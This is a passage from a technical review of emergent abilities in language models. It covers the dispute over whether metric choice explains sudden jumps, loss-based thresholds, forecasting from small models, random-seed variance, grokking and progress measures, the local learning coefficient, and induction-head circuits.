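Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer, and the jumps remained. But partial credit is not enough to make a metric smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues answered with simulations in which these metrics also fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly. BLEU, for example, combines matches on runs of one to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word run.

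Multiple-choice questions are harder for the metric explanation to account for, because the answer is usually a single letter rather than a long string of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps to the grading rule. In a two-option question, a model that raises its probability for the correct option from 10% to 49% still scores zero, while a further rise to 51% gives it full marks. When they switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

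Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a Brier score can improve while a model learns nothing about the questions. On a four-option exam where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model does better even though neither has connected a question with its answer. Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as progress. By their reckoning, only the largest model beat the equivalent baseline on the four tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues saw smooth improvement. This result depends on a guess about how the original scores were normalised, but the point about baselines holds even if the guess is wrong.

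In Wei and colleagues' data on three multiple-choice tasks, the smaller models became less extreme in their probabilities as size increased, without getting better at picking the right option. The loss on the correct answer fell well before accuracy rose, but the loss on the wrong answers fell too. The two losses separated only at about the size where accuracy rose.

A smooth metric may also fail to measure what people want from a model. Token edit distance treats 1,235 and 9,234 as equally good attempts at 1,234, though neither is usable in accounting. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, acknowledging that language models may still have emergent abilities and that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. For someone who needs fully correct sums, GPT-3 did go from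 useless to fairly reliable between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The choice of metric can explain this jump without a sudden change inside the network, but such a change remains possible.

### Plotting against loss

Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

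For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. They did not run this check on GSM8K, where models write out a solution and the $p^L$ argument applies most strongly. Scores also rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The result is therefore good evidence that improvement starts late, but not that it is sudden.

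Their definition of emergence, which replaces model size with loss, also accounts for the older results. If guessing counts as zero and $\eta$ is the threshold, the score is $f(\ell)$ when $\ell < \eta$ and 0 otherwise, where $f$ rises as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on size as $\ell(N) = \ell_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\beta}$, where $\ell_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The ability then appears when

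$$N > N_0\,(\eta - \ell_\infty)^{-1/\beta}$$

The old definition, based on model size, becomes a special case. A small model that trains for longer can reach the same loss threshold as a larger one, which helps to explain why LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Researchers can also look for emergence within a single training run by comparing early and late checkpoints. They could refute a claim that an ability emerges at a certain loss by finding two models with that loss, only one of which has the ability.

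The value of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it. The evidence for the threshold also comes from only three training runs. Du and colleagues trained 28 more models with up to 6 billion parameters, but none got clearly above chance on the four datasets in question. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss had equal capabilities, even across architectures and tokenizers, provided the training data was the same. However, knowing that two models will match isn't enough to predict what either can do.

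### Forecasting scores from smaller models

An ability counts as emergent under the scale-based definition only if extrapolation fails, so progress in forecasting can take abilities off the list. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the most optimistic case. Across 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, they fitted

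$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives zero, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $a$ are constants for each benchmark. Rearranged, this is $Q = \exp(-A/C^{a})$, the same shape as the $p^L$ curve but with compute in place of parameters. A curve that looks like a sudden jump can therefore be quite predictable to someone who fits the right formula. On models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used in the fit, the average error over 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

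Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and their fits became reliable only above a minimum amount of compute that differed between tasks. The method can forecast how an ability will grow after it becomes visible, but not when it will first appear, which is what Du's threshold concerns. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, a 2025 paper on predicting pass rates, found forecasts useful only when the largest fitted model had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that conventional fits for one model and benchmark do not carry over to others.

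Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to read or improved abruptly. Their results differ from those of Krajewski and colleagues at Apple partly because they looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss and counted S-shaped curves as failures. The Apple formula can fit an S-shape, but not a task on which larger models do worse. The tasks also differed, since the Apple team chose popular benchmarks and set aside scores near chance.

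Newer reviews treat the metric explanation as incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes many jumps partly to metrics or to mixtures of different tasks, but accepts that some reflect real transitions. It lists as an open problem whether anyone can forecast a threshold from small models and measurements of their internal state.

### What else differs between small and large models

Even a jump that appears under every metric may not be due to size. Rogers and Luccioni's objection about gaps between model sizes applies to several of these results. Gopher's MMLU result comes from comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 280-billion-parameter model that used about 43 times as much compute, with no model in between. Chinchilla, another DeepMind family with a jump on MMLU, has a 66-fold gap in compute.

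Training data can change along with size. The 69-billion-parameter LaMDA model, at which arithmetic scores rose sharply, was trained on 292 billion tokens, against 132 billion for the next smaller model. The kind of data matters too. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, and Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and splitting numbers into digits may explain this. In the Apple experiments, models trained only on a general web corpus stayed at chance on code and mathematics, though they improved on other tasks as compute grew.

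Small models may also do badly because nobody tuned them properly. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie, Cho and colleagues varied hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the configurations they tried came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 configurations per size they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. The models in the emergence debate are far larger, so the effect may be weaker for them. But giving every size the same modest amount of tuning could put the small ones at a disadvantage and make an ability look more dependent on scale than it is.

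Each point on the usual plot also comes from a single training run and a single prompt format, although a different random seed might change the score. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined, but followed a clean upward trend in another. The studies differed in architecture, question format and number of answer options. With one run and one format per size, researchers cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a new ability, a lucky run or a format that only the larger models can follow.

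## Repeated training runs and checkpoints

The remedy for having one training run per model size is to do many. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, using 250 random seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, a model sees two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes a sum with the digits in reverse order, with extra symbols to help it line up the digits. The counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at 60, while the addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40. A model could pass only by learning a procedure that works beyond the lengths it had seen.

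### Two clusters of runs

At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters. Some runs did well on the long sequences and others failed almost completely, although every run at a given size had the same architecture, settings and kind of data. Zhao and colleagues also plotted score against size, as is usual, for each seed of the counting task. One seed gave a sharp jump and another gave a nearly straight line. Sharing a seed doesn't connect runs at different sizes, because the starting weights of a small and a large model have nothing in common, so each curve is a series of separate random draws.

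To see how this can produce a jump, suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90% at every size, and only the share of successful runs changes.

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% |

The mean rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one model per size draws one run from each row. About 48% of the time, the plot will show a single upward jump, at either the second or the third size. Another 28% of the time, a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

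In the addition task, the most common score rose sharply at one point as models got deeper or wider. The mean, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs rose more gradually, except between two and three layers, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. When Zhao and colleagues varied width instead, successes appeared at two attention heads per layer. They take these sizes to be the minimum capacity for the task, and in both cases the most common score jumped only at a larger size. Models below the minimum don't succeed by chance. In the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on long sequences, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

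Researchers who train few models at each size can easily overestimate the minimum size at which training can succeed. If 20% of runs succeed at some size, a researcher who trains five models of that size has a 33% chance of seeing them all fail.

Training with several seeds can also help explain why some scores get worse with size. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then recovered as the models got wider, but the average among runs above 50% accuracy rose throughout. The mean fell because a smaller share of runs passed 50%. The same effect might explain some of the cases where Lourie, Hu and Cho saw scores fall with scale.

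### Language models with a partly fresh start

Training a language model from scratch 80 times takes a lot of compute, so Zhao and colleagues started from two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times per mixture, though an appendix gives 20 runs per mixture for the larger model.

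When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The larger model consistently reached that score at 10%.

Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near zero is not giving valid options. The two clusters therefore mainly separate models that had learned the answer format from models that had not. A prompt with worked examples might have moved some models from one cluster to the other, so the clusters are weaker evidence about knowledge than they first appear. The copies also shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so the experiment measures how much chance affects relearning a skill. The results of 80 full pretraining runs might vary more or less.

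Zhao and colleagues' grammar task avoids the second problem because they trained the models from scratch. The models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"), while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The training questions fitted both rules. With three layers, the scores of the 80 runs formed a single cluster around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some 0%, so each larger model applied one rule consistently, but the seed affected which rule it learned.

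### What the clusters change in the dispute over metrics

For addition, the runs still clustered when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with the highest loss on any single token of an answer, averaged over the test set. This measure changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so the clusters should have merged if all-or-nothing scoring were the whole explanation for jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests.

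On MMLU they used the loss instead of accuracy and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model at 10%, the result was significant at $p < 0.001$, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would produce a departure this large less than once in a thousand tries. Low-scoring models also formed clusters in the loss that were not visible in accuracy. Ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so the clusters don't just reflect some training runs going badly overall.

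The other side of the dispute must also concede that the size at which an ability appears in a published plot may only be where success becomes likely enough to show up in one run, rather than where models become able to learn it. The scale-based definition of emergence requires smaller models to lack the ability, so it gives no clear answer when a fifth of them have it. Forecasting the share of successful runs might also work where forecasting from single runs fails, in which case the ability would no longer count as emergent.

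Both sides are partly right. The metric produced the jumps in Schaeffer and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments, but the sudden appearance of successful runs at the minimum capacity looks like a real threshold, even if it comes earlier than the plots suggest.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar randomness in fully pretrained language models from the Pythia family, with ten seeds for each size from 14 to 410 million parameters. The same ability appeared at different points in training depending on the seed. It appeared earlier on average in larger models and never appeared in some small ones.

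### Late generalisation within one run

The best-studied jump within a training run is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A network that already fits its training examples perfectly keeps failing on new ones for a long time, then quickly starts getting them right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

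They worked out how the finished network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and scores every candidate answer $c$ with a handful of waves:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the strengths of the waves, which all peak when $c$ is the right answer. One wave would not be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, because with $k = 14$ an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 of the maximum. If all five waves have a strength of 1, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one scores 1.4. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

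Nanda and colleagues could then apply two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a jump, to earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general method develops. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network could do from memory alone.

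| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary losses barely moved while the network came to rely less on memorisation and more on the waves. Test performance jumped only during cleanup, after this general method had formed. Weight decay, a training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, probably caused both changes. The wave method works with smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay pushes the network towards it and later removes what the network had memorised.

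The jump also depends on the training conditions. The network did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. With enough training data, training and test losses fell together, with no delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI systems, describes further support for the idea that two circuits compete. That account predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on much less data, and later experiments confirmed it.

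Computing restricted loss during the plateau would have required knowing which frequencies the finished network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism. These are good evidence of how the network changed, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures cannot predict when a jump will happen and apply only to small networks on one task.

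### Hidden progress without memorisation

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found plateaus in networks that had nothing to memorise, because they got new random examples at every step. A plateau therefore doesn't require memorisation, even though grokking might suggest that it does. Each example was a string of bits, and the label depended on whether a few of them contained an odd number of ones. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible triples. A guess with two of the three bits right does no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't show that the network is getting closer.

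The error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. Two results suggest that training was not searching at random until it hit on the right bits. Random search would be most likely to succeed at the very start, but Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million random trials. Random search also should not depend much on the starting weights, but runs with the same starting weights and different data took similar amounts of time, while runs with different starting weights varied widely. This dependence on starting weights may be part of the reason seeds matter so much in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

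"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" (Barak et al., 2022) studies networks learning sparse parities, where the label depends on only a few of the input bits. It shows that the first updates already push slightly harder on the weights for those bits, and that training gradually amplifies this advantage. The largest change in any weight since the start, $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_\infty$, revealed progress while the error was still flat.

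### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how much the weights can change around a solution without making the loss much worse. Researchers don't need to know the solution in advance to use it. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

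$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient, and $c$ and $m$ are constants that matter less. Take a model with two weights. If its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the good settings form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If its loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight makes no difference, and the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights don't matter, and that the network is in effect simpler than its number of weights suggests.

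No one can compute that volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start from a checkpoint $w^*$, wander randomly through nearby settings while favouring those with low loss, and see how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

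Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model. In the first 900 steps, the model learned to predict each token from the one before. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. During the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. In-context learning improved at the same time. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

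Other seeds gave similar stages, so the boundaries are probably not accidents of one run. The evidence that they matter is weaker, because anyone who checks enough aspects of a model is likely to find a change in almost any period. Hoogland and colleagues say that future work has to establish a causal connection, and the 2025 journal version of their paper replaces "drives" in the title with "and". In theory, the coefficient is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one.

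### Testing the measures on other networks

Newer experiments on these measures have had mixed results. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked the local learning coefficient in two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed, although they estimated it from the training data alone. This is good evidence that it tracks grokking. However, it added little for detecting the jump in test accuracy, because a simpler measure of the curvature of the loss also peaked before the jump and then fell, and the two measures diverged only after the networks had generalised.

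The direction of the change is not a signature of a new ability either. The coefficient falls during grokking, but it rises in the standard examples from singular learning theory, as a model becomes more accurate but less simple.

Predicting *when* a network will grok is harder. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The hypothesis was that the delay depends on the drop in free energy, a quantity that combines the loss with the coefficient:

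$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $L$ is the loss. The relation had the predicted direction but fitted the data poorly. In a second type of network, even the direction depended on the method for identifying a transition, and Lakkapragada judged that test inconclusive.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports the most damaging result for the older measures. Lin and Wang trained networks to classify whether two numbers have the same parity. In four runs with plateaus of thousands of epochs, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. The movement of the weights levelled off early and did not predict the drop in test loss. A measure can therefore reveal thousands of epochs of hidden progress on one task but almost none on another that looks just as simple.

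Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay slightly for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect on the timing. Later, bigger increases reliably made the network generalise earlier, and bigger decreases delayed it. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, so something about how the network was learning had changed long before test accuracy rose.

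The method takes a lot of compute, with 3,310 extra branches of training for one example run. It also can't provide a live warning, because researchers must train each branch until it generalises to measure the delay. The results come from unusual runs, since only 177 of the first 1,000 networks reached 95% test accuracy, and Lin and Wang chose 30 with a long plateau and a sharp rise.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no analysis of the particular task and reports hidden progress in modular addition and sparse parity. However, these measures are harder to interpret than task-specific ones because they don't correspond directly to steps of the algorithm the network learns.

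### Sudden scores from gradual change

A sudden rise in test scores need not mean that the network has reorganised itself. Barak and colleagues' parity task gives an unusually clear counterexample. In an idealised network with three relevant bits, where all the weights start at 1, the weight $w$ on each relevant bit follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The weight reaches 2 at time 0.5, 4 at 0.75 and 100 at 0.99, while the weights on the irrelevant bits stay at 1. The error remains close to 50% until the relevant weights are large enough to outweigh all the irrelevant ones combined, then falls sharply. Barak and colleagues proved that, for long strings, the error of such a network stays at 49% or higher for nearly all the time before it succeeds. The same equation holds throughout, so no new mechanism takes over at any point.

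Conversely, different causes can produce the same curve. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events. In the simple model it analyses, the useful feature can be almost fully learned while leftover noise keeps accuracy below the chosen threshold. Accuracy then jumps when the noise becomes small enough, much as in Nanda and colleagues' cleanup phase.

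The choice of threshold and timing matters more in language models, whose curves are rarely as clean. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measures a delay in learning grammar as the number of training steps between reaching 80% accuracy on a set of examples that stands in for the training data and reaching 80% on another set. A different threshold could give a different delay, and with checkpoints every 100 steps, any change that takes fewer steps looks instantaneous. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts a model size as consistently grokking only if all ten seeds show a delay. This rule is stricter than looking for the first success, so size thresholds from the two methods aren't comparable.

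Plotting training steps on a logarithmic scale can also make a gradual change look sudden, because it squeezes late training together. Steps 8,500 to 17,000 take up as much room as steps 1 to 2. Hoogland and colleagues located their stages on such a scale. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for sudden changes on a linear scale of training steps instead, to rule out this explanation.

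Most of these networks are tiny, and the largest, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, had only part of its weights reset. Developers of the largest models can save checkpoints, but they can't afford hundreds of full training runs. If such a model suddenly acquires an ability, they usually can't tell whether nearly every run of that size would have acquired it or they were lucky.

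## Circuits as an explanation of emergence

A developer who has the budget for only one training run can still examine the network to find what changed when an ability appeared. Nanda and colleagues did this for a network trained on addition modulo 113, and traced the late jump in test accuracy to a computation that uses sine and cosine waves. A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. If abilities in language models appear when circuits form, circuits could explain emergence, which a curve of test scores cannot do.

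### How an induction head works

The best-studied circuit in language models continues repeated text. Take the random words "kettle moss violin nine kettle moss". Anyone who spots the repetition will expect "violin" next, and a transformer can predict it with two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies into each position a record of the token just before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
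|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | kettle | moss | violin | nine | kettle | moss |
| Record of the previous token | none | kettle | moss | violin | nine | kettle |

The second head is the induction head. At position 6, it compares the current token, "moss", with the records at earlier positions and finds a match at position 3. It then copies the token there, "violin", and raises its logit.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it makes that token more likely as the next prediction. If "violin" followed "moss" the first time, the head raises the probability of "violin" when "moss" appears again. The model could not have learned this pairing in pretraining, so the weights supply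 only the procedure, and the content of the answer comes from the context. If "spoon" replaces "violin" in the text, the same circuit predicts "spoon". The circuit explains why the prompt has this effect, so the two are not rival explanations of the output.

Some heads that meet this definition also match looser patterns. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines of the same type. Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, then gave a number for the type of pair. When the model had to predict the number, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the right type, though the words often differed.

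### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, with one run each. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss was on a text's 500th token than on its 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically assigns the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with only one layer never formed them, and their in-context learning hardly improved.

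The models' mistakes also fit the explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, predictions after the change were better for the end of "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times, but worse for the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A general improvement in the model would not obviously produce that error.

Even so, the two changes may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may have been learning at this point to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. The timing is also known less exactly for the large models, which had only about 15 checkpoints.

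To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. In attention, every position $j$ has a key $k_j$, a list of numbers that later positions use to judge its relevance. The modified heads blend each key with the one before it:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $s$ between 0 and 1. The key for "violin" can now carry information about "moss" without relying on another head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

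Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The results were harder to interpret in small models with feed-forward layers, and the researchers did not run this test on their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to predict artificial sequences. Without induction heads, the two smaller models performed at chance, and the largest did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference to any of the three models.

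### Patching a later checkpoint into an earlier one

Removing a head shows that the finished network depends on it, but the ability may have appeared when some other part changed. Baherwani and colleagues tested this possibility in the same Pythia runs that showed how much the seed affects when an ability appears. They used four simple tasks: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying an indirect object. In the last task, the model is given text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

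Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as having emerged once the correct token became the model's most likely prediction. In each run that acquired the ability, they compared the first checkpoint that met this criterion with the one before, usually 1,000 steps earlier in a run of 143,000. The probability of the correct token jumped between the two. That probability is continuous, so right-or-wrong scoring cannot have created the jump.

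They then used activation patching to find out what had changed. An attention head's output is the product $SV$, where $S$ records how much each position attends to each earlier one, and $V$ holds the information available at each position. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint, saved one head's attention pattern $S'$, and ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint with that head's output changed to $S'V$. The earlier checkpoint still computed $V$ with its own weights. They did this for each head separately, ranked the heads by how much the patch raised the probability of the correct token, and patched up to 16 of the best together.

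The patches recovered most of the ability. Patching more heads recovered more of it, so no single head was responsible. Copying a string, for example, needed both parts of an induction circuit: a head that attended to the previous token and a head that copied.

The patch provides causal evidence, which timing alone does not. A thousand steps of training change every part of a network, so a new attention pattern might simply accompany whatever produced the ability. Because the patch brings in only the attention patterns, the earlier checkpoint would still have failed if it had also lacked some other essential part. The prompt was the same in both runs, so the difference between the checkpoints cannot be a prompt effect.

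The patch does not explain how the later model arrives at those patterns. In the indirect-object task, one head's attention moved from "John" to "Mary" as the ability emerged. Copying that pattern into the earlier checkpoint supplies the choice of name. The result shows that the earlier model could already use a name its heads attended to, but could not yet choose the right one.

There are also reasons to doubt that each ability comes from one fixed circuit. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so Baherwani and colleagues mostly analysed one prompt per task. In the 410-million-parameter models, the overlap between the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts was on average almost five times what would be expected by chance, but in one seed it was only 1.4 times. They also chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure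 recovery, so recovery would probably be lower on a new prompt.

If language models learn thousands of small skills this way, each at a different time, the many jumps can add up to a smooth curve. This would explain how pretraining loss can fall steadily while individual abilities appear suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues take this idea from Michaud and colleagues.

### A task where the right pattern is known

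In ordinary text nobody knows which attention pattern is correct, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task in which they did. The model sees a random string of 16 bits, $x$, and has to produce a second string:

$$x' = Ax \bmod 2$$

$A$ is a fixed grid of zeros and ones with three ones in every row. Each row picks out three bits of the first string, and the matching bit of the second string is 1 if an odd number of those three are ones. Every row is a small version of the parity task that Barak and colleagues used. To get a bit of the second string right, the model has to attend to the three positions that its row picks out.

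A one-layer transformer learned the rows one at a time, with long plateaus in the loss followed by sudden drops. The order varied with the random seed. During one drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined, two heads that had attended almost equally to every position began attending to the right positions for a single row.

They then trained new models with a constant multiple of $A$ added to the attention scores, which directed the heads to the right positions from the start. These models learned smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per row, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the added term finished in under 1,000. The parity calculation was the same in both cases, so the plateau must have come from the difficulty of finding the right positions.

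Rows with a moderate number of relevant bits were the hardest to learn. This may be partly because there are more possible combinations. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. Longer texts also made learning harder. In a second task, each cell in a row depended only on itself and its two neighbours, but no model made progress in 10,000 steps when there were 512 cells. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise reports that induction heads take longer to form when the context is longer.

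Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks, possibly because each head has a separate chance of finding the pattern. If each head had a 5% chance of finding it by a certain step, the chance that at least one would succeed is 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. This would help explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. However, on the task with $A$, models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a one-layer model succeeded. An MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes positions in a fixed, learned way instead of using attention, learned about ten times as fast as a transformer.

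The correct positions in the task with $A$ never change, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in every text. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that patterns that vary with the text may behave differently, and that nobody knows whether their results extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

### Grammar and the Othello board

In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported a similar jump for grammar in BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. According to Baherwani and colleagues, the training loss dropped suddenly when specific attention heads learned syntactic structure. Krakauer and colleagues point to a study of this kind as a candidate for real emergence, because the new structure also seemed to allow a simpler description of the network.

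Their other candidate is the Othello model. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found a representation of the board inside the network. A board position is a good example of a coarse-grained description because the next legal moves depend only on where the pieces are and whose turn it is, not on the order of the earlier moves.

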